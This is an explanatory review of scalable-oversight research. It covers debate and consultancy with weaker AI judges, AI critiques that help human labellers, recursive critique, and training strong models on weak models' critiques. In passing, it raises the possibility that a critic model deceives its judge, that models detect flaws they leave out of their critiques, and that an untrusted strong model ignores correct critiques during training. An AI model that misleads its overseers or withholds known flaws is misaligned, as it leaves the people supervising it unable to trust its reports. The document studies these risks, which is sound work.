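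| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 69 | 3 | 33 | 14 |
| Debate | 71 | 1 | 22 | 25 |

An F1 score describes how well the judge picks out one class of answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Under consultancy, the judge accepted 69 of the 72 correct answers but also 33 of the 47 wrong ones. Its F1 score was therefore 0.79 for correct answers and 0.44 for wrong answers. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.62. Under debate, the two scores were 0.86 and 0.68, for a macro-F1 of 0.77. A judge that accepted every answer would be right 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

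Macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject answers about equally often. If half of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept answers, so some of debate's advantage could come from this bias. Most of it probably doesn't, because judges also gave fewer wrong verdicts with debate than with consultancy. The share of wrong verdicts fell from 19.5% to 12.1% for the larger Qwen pair, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Opus.

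Most of the improvement came from judges no longer accepting wrong answers. This correction is the more valuable one if the labels will train a student, because accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The effect depends on which errors the judge makes without a critique. With no commentary, Opus 4.5 tended to be too strict, rejecting correct answers on 21.0% of all items. The critic's opening statement cut this to 0.8%, while the share of wrong answers it accepted rose slightly, from 16.0% to 19.2%.

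### The critic's advantage and the judge's checking

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critique helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of repeating it.

Whether a critique helps depends on whether the assistant checks answers better than the judge does. All five assistants checked answers better than they produced them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves, and were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged a given answer. But this was equally true of the pairs that gained nothing, so it can't explain why the others gained.

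Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written verdicts to find out whether the judges were checking. A verdict counted as checked if the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input or rederiving the puzzle's rule. The rates below are for correct verdicts only.

| Assistant and judge | Judge's errors, answer only (%) | Critic's errors (%) | Judge's errors, answer and critique (%) | Verdicts checked, consultancy → debate (%) |
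| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 22 | 11 | 11 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 9 | 9 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37 | 22 | 20 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 17 | 20 | 18 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25 | 24 | 23 | 67 → 53 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic made far fewer errors than the unaided judge, and the judge checked nearly everything. In the other two pairs, the critic made errors about as often as the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. When the judge saw only the critic's opening statement, its checking rate fell further, to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 25% for Qwen3-4B.

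Two of the published transcripts show the difference. One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total for three nodes is five, but the proposer's program accepted smaller totals. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the program on the problem statement's examples, found that it passed and approved it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a test case that neither debater had tried, saw the program fail and rejected it.

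In the other transcript, a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic identified that input. The gpt-oss-20B judge made a table of test cases that wrongly listed a special rule for zero as part of the program, and it approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The two conditions held together in three pairs and failed together in two, so these five pairs can't show whether checking matters separately. Checking may have contributed little to accuracy here, because in every pair the judge with a critique made about as many errors as the critic, as it would have if it had simply copied the critic's verdict. When the critic is no better than the judge, copying and checking lead to much the same score, so the critic's lack of an advantage is enough to explain both failures.

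Another experiment gives more direct evidence that critiques help when the critic has an advantage over the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy and stayed at about 0.84 under debate. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the better judge had less to learn from the critic.

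Checking matters more when the strong model can't be trusted, because a judge that copies the critic then gives no protection. That is the case weak judges are kept for, but the experiment did not test it. The prompts told the proposer and critic that they could both win, which gave the critic no incentive to mislead. The high checking rates in the successful pairs are encouraging, but nobody has shown that these judges would catch a critic trying to deceive them.

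### One critique is enough, at least for labelling

Removing the later speeches made almost no difference. The successful judges gave the same verdict with the full exchange as with only the critic's opening statement on 94% to 99% of problems. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the extra speeches changed 104 verdicts from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject, with no gain in macro-F1. A full debate on one puzzle cost about $0.49 with the Gemini pair, compared with $0.13 for an opening critique and a verdict.

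More text from the proposer's side did not help either. A second consultant that independently solved the problem and defended its own answer had no reliable effect for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. The judge seems to benefit from an independent check of the answer rather than from more argument. A rejoinder did help a handicapped judge in the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, but that was during training, where the models adapt to the judge. Elasky and colleagues limit their own result to labelling.

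The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own test. Without those instructions, the 35B Qwen judge improved by 8 points under consultancy and by 1 point under debate, so the original prompt had made consultancy look worse than it was. For gpt-oss-20B, the shorter prompt lowered every score, partly because the judge more often failed to produce a readable verdict. Changing the prompt did not alter which pairs gained among the two that Elasky and colleagues retested, but one gain was 14 points with one prompt and 7 with another.

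There are other reasons for caution. The samples cannot rule out a gain of 3 to 5 points for the two pairs that seemed not to benefit. No person checked the Claude reviewer's classifications. Every judge came from the same model family as its critic, so the two may share blind spots. Programs and puzzles also have answers that a judge can test, which research plans often lack.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers measure the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before they rely on critiques. This is sensible for tasks where correct labels are expensive, but it doesn't help where nobody can produce them.

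### Why assigned sides give weaker results

Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a less consistent benefit. They compared debate with having the judge answer directly, on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate helped when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had all of the information.

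Hiding text from the judge guarantees the assistant an advantage, because it can quote evidence the judge lacks. Without hidden text, the assistant's only advantage is skill, which varies with the task and the models. This fits the idea that the critic must know better than the judge. However, Elasky and colleagues don't claim to have reconciled the two studies, and their diagnostic doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

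Whether a model can choose its side probably matters as well. When two debaters must defend opposing answers, one of them always argues for a falsehood, and the judge learns nothing from their disagreement. A critic that can choose its side gives the judge a useful signal by agreeing or disagreeing, even before the judge reads its argument. The critic for the larger Qwen pair was right 89% of the time.

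In a recent experiment, strong debaters with assigned sides gave AI judges little reliable help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about little-known science and technology. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. It made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly chance. The larger judges were already right on most questions, so a well-argued falsehood had more correct verdicts to overturn than the debate had wrong ones to correct.

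Giving a weak judge less to evaluate may help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the stronger models jointly reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. It reports that judge accuracy improved by 12.9% on average, and by as much as 27.5% in some conditions. This makes checking easier for judges that would otherwise summarise the arguments, but it relies on the stronger models to identify the point that decides the question.

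### People who read critiques

Experiments with human judges began before language models could judge well. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) finetuned models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half worked alone, and half saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

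Labellers with help found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the summaries written by the model itself, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

We can't tell from those figures alone whether labellers found real flaws or just made plausible complaints. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some writers plant a subtle flaw in a summary and describe it. Labellers who saw AI critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. The writers also judged the labellers' criticisms, and accepted 71% as valid from labellers who saw AI critiques and 73% from those who didn't.

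Because the validity rate hardly changed, the labellers made more false criticisms as well as more true ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and, at the reported validity rates, invalid ones would have risen from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Whether the labels improve depends on how the labeller uses these criticisms. A labeller who rejects a summary for any flaw will reject more good summaries, but one who weighs how serious the flaws are might not.

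Saunders and colleagues measured how many flaws people found, not whether their overall ratings became more accurate, so the study doesn't settle when critiques help a weak judge label correctly. They first tried having labellers compare two answers, which is closer to the labels used in RLHF, but found that task harder to work with. The study also used summaries, which are fairly easy to check, and had no independent standard for a good summary.

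In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to model-written code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that a person working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. The critic also invented problems, and McAleese and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination. A critic that reports more of its suspicions will catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms, so the right balance depends on how well the reader can dismiss a false alarm.

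### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help people and which mislead them. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Individual raters were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among them was right on 80.6%.

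A majority vote among human raters was 71.3% accurate on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Jain and colleagues therefore gave these sentences to people and accepted the fact-checker's labels for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output while they judged the difficult sentences. Unaided raters in this round scored 69.3%. Raters scored significantly higher, at 73.3%, only when they saw search results and quotations from web pages without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict.

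Splitting the results by whether the fact-checker was right shows why. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% accuracy on sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than raters with no help on sentences it had judged wrongly. The quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did no harm where it was wrong. Sang and colleagues' small judge similarly gained from background facts but not from arguments. With only quotations or background facts, the judge had to reach the conclusion itself.

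One group read two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. These raters were no more accurate than unaided ones, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. The second argument seems to have stopped them from trusting the first too much, but it also removed the benefit of reading just one. Jain and colleagues think the raters may have ignored both arguments.

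The combined system reached 91.3% with quotations for the raters and a majority vote, but the advantage did not last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, practice had raised the raters' unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made the raters less accurate. This agrees with the finding that the critic must have an advantage over the judge, since the raters had improved and the assistant had not.

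Carro and colleagues found that debate worked better with human judges than with AI judges. They recruited non-experts and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the debate group, each person chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

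The debate group improved by a statistically significant amount, but the evidence that debate helps more than consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points above, but the percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. A final accuracy of 57.6% on a two-way choice would also produce very noisy labels.

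Verdicts were more accurate when they were filtered by confidence or combined by vote. People who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. This gives some support to Radhakrishnan's suggestion of training only on confident choices, although raising the cutoff to 85 added only one percentage point of accuracy and kept just over a quarter of the verdicts. When small groups voted, with each vote weighted by confidence, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%.

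People can also write critiques for models. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained people criticise a model's video descriptions, and the model then rewrites them.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't report

Elasky and colleagues in effect tested self-critique, since the proposer and critic were two instances of the same model. By their published rates, the Gemini critic approved 22% of the wrong answers it read, the larger Qwen critic 27%, Opus 4.6 about half, and gpt-oss-120B slightly more than half. In at least 85% of the cases that the Claude reviewer examined, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within that framing.

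Invented objections were rarer, affecting at most 2% of the puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. A judge can easily test a false claim about a puzzle's rule against the worked examples, but a false account of what a program does looks convincing to a judge that can't run it.

Not every missing objection is a blind spot. A model may have information about a flaw that never appears in its critique, and Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this. They sampled two answers from a model and chose between them by two different methods:

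- The model gave each answer a score for how likely it was to contain a flaw, and they kept the answer with the better score.
- The model wrote a critique of each answer, a person decided whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

If the scores select better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect differences in quality that it doesn't put into words. This was the case for summaries and for logic problems that ask for true-or-false values to satisfy a formula. For addition and reading comprehension, the critiques selected better answers than the scores. On these two tasks and the logic problems, a program that had the correct answers checked the critiques instead of a person. That could partly explain why the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension, since the model could guess at a flaw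 and the program would confirm or reject the guess.

In the summary task, the gap between scores and critiques was about the same for small and large models. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious flaws. But their ability to detect flaws grew at about the same pace, so their critiques didn't reveal a larger share of the flaws they could detect.

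None of this implies that the models were hiding anything. A score can draw on clues that aren't flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor. Some flaws are also hard to put into words. And these models learned to write critiques by imitating people, so they were unlikely to raise an objection that no labeller would have raised. Whatever the reason, a weak supervisor can act only on what the critique contains. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' opposed rewards are one attempt to give the critic an incentive to say more.

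### Critiques of critiques

If the judge can't evaluate a critique, a critique of that critique might help. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each level is easier to judge than the one below it, and compares this to a manager who reviews subordinates' assessments instead of every detail of the work.

In their procedure, a critic reads two independent responses to a question, compares them and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the responses and two of these critiques, then gives its own answer. A third-level critic reads the same material and two second-level critiques.

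Wen, Lou and colleagues first tested the idea on people alone. Thirty-two graduates answered 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five tests or criticised answers to them. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% for direct answers, 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% for a third level of critique. On the other four tests, accuracy also rose with each level they tried.

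However, each higher level draws on more people's work. A second-level critique takes about as much effort as five direct answers, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote of five such answers.

| Test | Direct answers, majority vote (%) | Critiques, majority vote (%) | Critique of critiques (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College English | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
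| Chinese reading | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

With effort held equal, a critique of critiques beat voting on direct answers by between 2 and 9 points. It beat voting on ordinary critiques by at most 4 points, which is fewer than three questions out of 64, and by almost nothing on two of the tests. The results support the view that criticising is easier than answering, but they provide much less evidence about whether the advantage continues at higher levels.

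In another experiment, closer to supervising an AI, people judged responses and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models on hard mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the people did. Reading two AI responses greatly improved people's accuracy. In mathematics, with the 72-billion-parameter model, it rose from 43.8% to 68.8%, above the model's own 63.3%.

Adding the model's critiques of its responses had a less consistent effect. In mathematics, people's accuracy rose 3.1 points with the smaller model and 1.6 points with the larger one. In English, it rose 7.8 points with the smaller model but fell 3.1 points with the larger one. Another level of critique lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. The percentages imply 64 questions per test, so most of these changes amount to one to three questions. People benefited mainly from reading the model's answers, and there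 is only weak evidence that recursive critique helps further.

Wen, Lou and colleagues also had models run the whole procedure without people, and in most cases the critiques were no more accurate than the first responses. On mathematics questions that it often got wrong, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose slightly but steadily, from 31.7% for its first responses to 35.9% at the third level. Some of this rise would have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected questions on which the first responses did badly.

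The critics' accuracy on different inputs suggests where the procedure failed. When Qwen2.5-14B read one correct and one wrong response, it gave the correct answer 55.5% of the time. When both responses were wrong, it gave the correct answer 1.1% of the time, and the second and third levels of critique reached at most 1.6%. Gemma2 9B, the other model tested this way, also hardly ever supplied a correct answer that neither response contained, even with more levels of critique. Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger critic might be better at choosing between two responses.

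## Can a weak model train a stronger one with critiques instead of labels?

In the experiments so far, a strong model advises a weak judge, which supplies the label. The weak model can instead critique the strong model's answer and leave the strong model to decide what to change. The weak model then doesn't have to judge whether the answer is right. It might detect a missing case in a proof that it couldn't complete itself.

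In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a training method called on-policy critique distillation. "On-policy" means the model trains on answers it has just written, and "distillation" means training one model to match another's predictions. They argue that a critic only has to point in a useful direction, for example by mentioning a missing condition, because the strong model has the knowledge to work out the rest. Burns and colleagues made a similar argument about weak labels.

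### How critique distillation works

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model reads each answer and writes a critique.
3. The strong model revises the answer with the critique in view.
4. A filter keeps the critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique also passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
5. The strong model trains, without seeing the critique, to make the predictions it would have made with it.

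In the last step, the same model is both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher sees the critique. For a question $x$, an original answer $y$ and a critique $f$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y,f)\in S}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of examples that passed the filter, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) given the answer so far, $y_{<t}$. The KL divergence measures how far the predictions without the critique are from the predictions with it, and is zero when they match. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the predictions with the critique fixed as a target.

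Suppose the original answer contains a faulty step, and the model gave the first token of that step a probability of 0.6. If the model gives that token only 0.2 after reading the critique, training pushes the 0.6 down towards 0.2 and makes the alternatives more likely. Over many examples, the model should learn to avoid such steps even without a critique.

The revised answer isn't part of this formula. It is used only to test the critique, and the test is loose. The reviser gets the whole original answer, while the teacher gets the critique and only the part of the answer up to the current token. The filter can also keep a critique of an answer that was already correct, as long as the revised answer is also correct.

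### Results before any training

Jin and colleagues first checked whether weak critiques help a strong model that isn't being trained. A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model criticised a 14-billion-parameter one on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

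The results use pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. In three other conditions, the strong model revised all k answers with a single critique. The "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a correct one, the "worst" had done the reverse, and the third was chosen at random.

| Accuracy (%) | GPQA pass@1 | GPQA pass@16 | IFEval pass@1 | IFEval pass@16 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@16 |
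| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model alone | 50.5 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| A weak critique for each answer | 52.0 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Best critique, reused | 51.5 | 92.4 | 73.8 | 90.9 | – | – |
| Random critique, reused | 52.0 | 87.4 | 71.3 | 88.5 | – | – |
| Worst critique, reused | 51.5 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 | – | – |

The pass@16 figures look impressive, but pass@k rewards variety as well as accuracy. If each attempt is independent and correct with probability $p$, then

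$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Random guessing among four options has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@16 of 99%. The strong model's pass@16 on GPQA is only 83.8% because it repeats the same wrong answers. A critique that prompted it to switch options would therefore raise pass@16 even without containing any scientific information. This may explain much of the gain, since pass@16 rose by 6.6 points and pass@1 by only 1.5, or about three questions. A user who needs one answer would also have to work out which of the 16 was correct.

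The 10.5-point rise in pass@1 on IFEval is much harder to dismiss. On AIME, pass@1 and pass@16 each rose by two problems. Each critiqued answer requires the strong model to write twice. If we account for this by comparing eight critiqued answers with 16 ordinary ones, the critiqued answers still lead by 2.5 points on GPQA and 10 on IFEval, but trail by one problem on AIME.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the quality of the critique matters and that a good critique carries over to other answers. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it looks. They used the correct answers to choose as "best" a critique that had already fixed one of the k answers, and pass@k counts the question as solved if the critique fixes that same answer again. At pass@1 there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst conditions should differ only by chance, but on IFEval they range from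 68.3% to 73.8%. Either chance alone can produce differences larger than the 3-point spread at pass@16, or the published description of the procedure is incomplete.

### Is it the critique or the second attempt?

Even with the worst critiques, the strong model scored higher on IFEval than it did alone, by 6.7 points at pass@1 and 10.2 at pass@16. This suggests that part of the gain comes from a second attempt, when the model can reread the instructions and fix what it missed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many questions may have had no harmful critique to select. Jin and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is to ask the strong model to revise its answer without a critique.

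Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) compared revision with and without critiques in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Revision with critiques from the 0.6B model scored an average of 4.6 to 11.1 points higher than revision without a critique on planning, summarising, logic puzzles and making code faster. This is the best evidence that weak critiques add something beyond a retry. However, the averages include small models as writers and revisers, so they don't separately measure how much a tiny critic helps when a large model both writes and revises.

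Varying the critic's size changed scores on these tasks by only 4 to 9 points, while varying the reviser's size changed them by 13 to 50. Yang and colleagues rated samples of the critiques by hand. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's comments were not misleading, compared with 70% of the largest critic's. The largest critic's main advantage was that it found more of the errors.

They then examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser had made a good answer worse. In 41 of them, the reviser damaged correct parts of the answer while trying to apply a critique that was not misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored. A weak critic is therefore less of a problem when the reviser is strong, as it is in critique distillation.

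*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 13 open models that took turns as student and teacher. The student's identity explained 77% to 97% of the variation in how much students improved, and the teacher's explained 1% to 12%. In 29% to 41% of comparisons between two teachers, the one that was worse at the task taught better.

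But retries accounted for much of the improvement. On olympiad mathematics, ten attempts raised accuracy by 20.7 points without feedback and by 36.9 with feedback from each student's best teacher. The second figure is inflated because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher after seeing the results. A program with the correct answers also stopped each series of attempts at the first success, so even without feedback, a retry indicated that the previous answer was wrong.

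Revising an answer can make it worse when nothing indicates that it was already good enough. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), models revised translations after reading critiques, and mean quality fell from 83.5 to 82.1. Quality rose by 3.3 points for German-to-Chinese translations but fell by 5.0 for English-to-Spanish ones. Good translations have less to correct than weak ones and are easy to over-edit, so a critic that always finds something to criticize is poorly suited to a strong model that is usually right.

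### Results after training

In their training experiments, Jin and colleagues used the two Phi-4 models for instruction-following and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic for Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions. They measured average accuracy over eight answers and pass@8.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Best during training | Last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, average | 61.6 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
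| IFEval, pass@8 | 76.0 | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| GPQA, average | 38.2 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| GPQA, pass@8 | 70.2 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

The instruction-following result is fairly convincing evidence that the model improved. Average accuracy was above its starting value at every check and ended 7 points up. The science result is much weaker. The test had only 121 questions, and average accuracy peaked after the sixth round, while pass@8 peaked after the tenth, when average accuracy had nearly returned to its starting value. Average accuracy across all ten rounds was 40.5%, a gain of about 2 points. The training loss on this task also roughly quadrupled.

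Jin and colleagues report results only for their method and the untrained model. They contrast their method with training on weak labels and on correct answers but report results for neither, so we can't calculate a PGR or tell whether critiques beat labels from the same weak model. Another useful test would be to replace every critique with a fixed message such as "check your work". If the stronger model improved as much, the weak model's comments would have contributed nothing.

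The most important missing comparison is with training on correct answers, because the filter already uses them. It keeps a critique only if the revision is correct, so the revision has to be checked for every training question. A developer who has those answers could reward the model directly for getting them right.

### Critique-GRPO and the answer key

Another experiment suggests how much those rewards can achieve alone. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each question, rewards the correct ones, and makes answers more likely if they score above the group's average. When every answer in the group is wrong, the extended method, Critique-GRPO, gives the model a critique of each answer, has the model revise it, and adds some of the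 revisions to the training group.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote the revisions and Qwen3-8B trained on them. The "weaker" model is an earlier version of the same size, without the later training. It didn't write the critique, which was a template sentence stating that the solution was incorrect and giving the correct answer.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks (%) |
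| --- | --- |
| None | 53.2 |
| GRPO, rewards for correct answers only | 63.8 |
| Critique-GRPO, weaker model's revisions, critiques state the answer | 65.6 |
| Critique-GRPO, own revisions, critiques state the answer | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, own revisions, step-by-step critiques | 68.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report a weak-to-strong gain of 12.3 points, but rewards for correct answers account for 10.5. Of the remaining 1.8 points, 1.25 come from solving three more problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024. A version of GRPO with some of the same simplifications as Critique-GRPO scored 64.5%, which would cut the remaining gain to 1.1 points. The experiment shows that a strong model can learn from a weaker model's revisions without harm, and perhaps with a small benefit, but not that a weak model can supervise without an answer key.

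Their other results cast some doubt on the idea that a general direction is enough. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 7B Qwen model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When told only that its solution was wrong, it solved 7% of these, and adding the correct answer didn't help. With step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, it solved 55%. The content of the critique apparently matters a great deal on questions a model persistently gets wrong, and a weak critic may not be able to supply content that helps.

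### Learning from small models' mistakes

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, need even less from the weak models, which only supply wrong answers. Small models answer about 15,000 mathematics questions, and their responses are checked against an answer key. GPT-4o-mini then sorts the wrong responses by type of error and writes a critique of each response. Without further training, a large model answers new questions with up to five of these critiques in its prompt, chosen to cover the most common errors in its model family.

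This works because related models fail in similar ways. The ranking of error types in three small Qwen models combined correlated at 0.91 with the ranking in the 72B model, compared with 0.46 for small Llama models. On four mathematics benchmarks, the 72B model averaged 56.8% with ordinary worked examples and 59.9% with the selected critiques. It averaged 57.3% with the small models' wrong answers and no critiques, and 57.8% with critiques whose error types were shuffled. Most of the benefit therefore depends on matching the critique to the likely error.

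The advantage averaged only 0.3 points over the best alternatives, which sample several answers and take a vote. The method's main attraction is that it uses less compute, since the large model answers once instead of five times. Little of the supervision can be credited to the small models, because GPT-4o-mini wrote every critique.

CritICL does get more use out of existing labels, though. On graduate-level science questions, ordinary worked examples gave 68.6%, critiques of science mistakes 74.4%, and critiques of mathematics mistakes 72.6%. Labels in one subject can therefore help in another that has none.

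### When critiques could replace labels

Critiques can replace human labels where a program can check the result, as with word limits or software tests. The program can then do the filtering at any scale without a person. But ordinary reinforcement learning also works well in these cases, so critiques mainly help with questions the model would otherwise keep failing.

A developer without an answer key could let another model judge the revisions. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) train critics this way in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarding a critique when a 72B model prefers the revised answer to the original. Training raised their 7B critic's score, which is how often the revision was preferred, from 70.8% to 81.1%. Models that revised their own answers without this critic scored 72.6%, so the critic outperformed self-revision only after training. The method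 doesn't require correct answers, but it does require a judge that can tell which answer is better. If the weak model is the judge, it is again providing labels, with the same difficulties that debate and strong critics are meant to solve.

The more interesting option, which nobody has yet reported trying, is to drop the filter and train on all of the critiques, good and bad. This would need no labels, because the untrained models in Jin and colleagues' first experiment revised their answers without access to the correct ones, which were used only for scoring. The 10-point gain on IFEval is a good reason to try this, but the 1.5-point gain on GPQA suggests that it would achieve little on hard science questions. Bad critiques could also harm the model being trained, since Zhang and colleagues found that training deteriorated when they reversed the verdicts in their critiques.

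Even if the filter had perfect answers, the training set would leave out any errors that the strong model won't correct when asked. This is a problem if the strong model can't be trusted, because it chooses which critiques to follow and can ignore good ones as well as bad ones. If it ignores a correct critique, its revision stays wrong and the filter discards the critique.

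## Why do more accurate labels not always make a better student?

Most assisted pipelines still train the student on labels, but the student rarely improves as much as its labels do. One reason is that it tends to copy its supervisor's errors when they follow a pattern it can learn, and to average out the rest. Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students, so the number of corrected labels isn't enough to judge how much the assistance helped.

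### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two supervisors judge proposed answers to science questions, a tenth of which are about chemistry. Supervisor A labels 70% of the answers correctly and makes its mistakes at random. Supervisor B labels 90% correctly but mislabels every chemistry answer.

With the usual training loss, a student learns to predict how often each kind of item gets a Yes label. When the proposed answer is right, A labels it Yes 70% of the time, so the student's probability of Yes settles near 0.7 and, because that is above one half, the student answers Yes. Given enough data, it judges nearly everything correctly, even though 30% of its training labels were wrong. B's student learns to reverse the verdict on chemistry items, so its accuracy stays at 90%, and more data only makes it more confident in those wrong answers.

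If the student takes a majority vote among similar training items, A's student is right 84% of the time with five similar items, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. The less accurate supervisor therefore produces the better student only when there are more than about nine similar items.

The same distinction applies to people who judge AI outputs. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats noise in human judgements as a problem that enough sampling can overcome, and systematic error as a separate problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) trace some systematic errors to human evaluators' biases.

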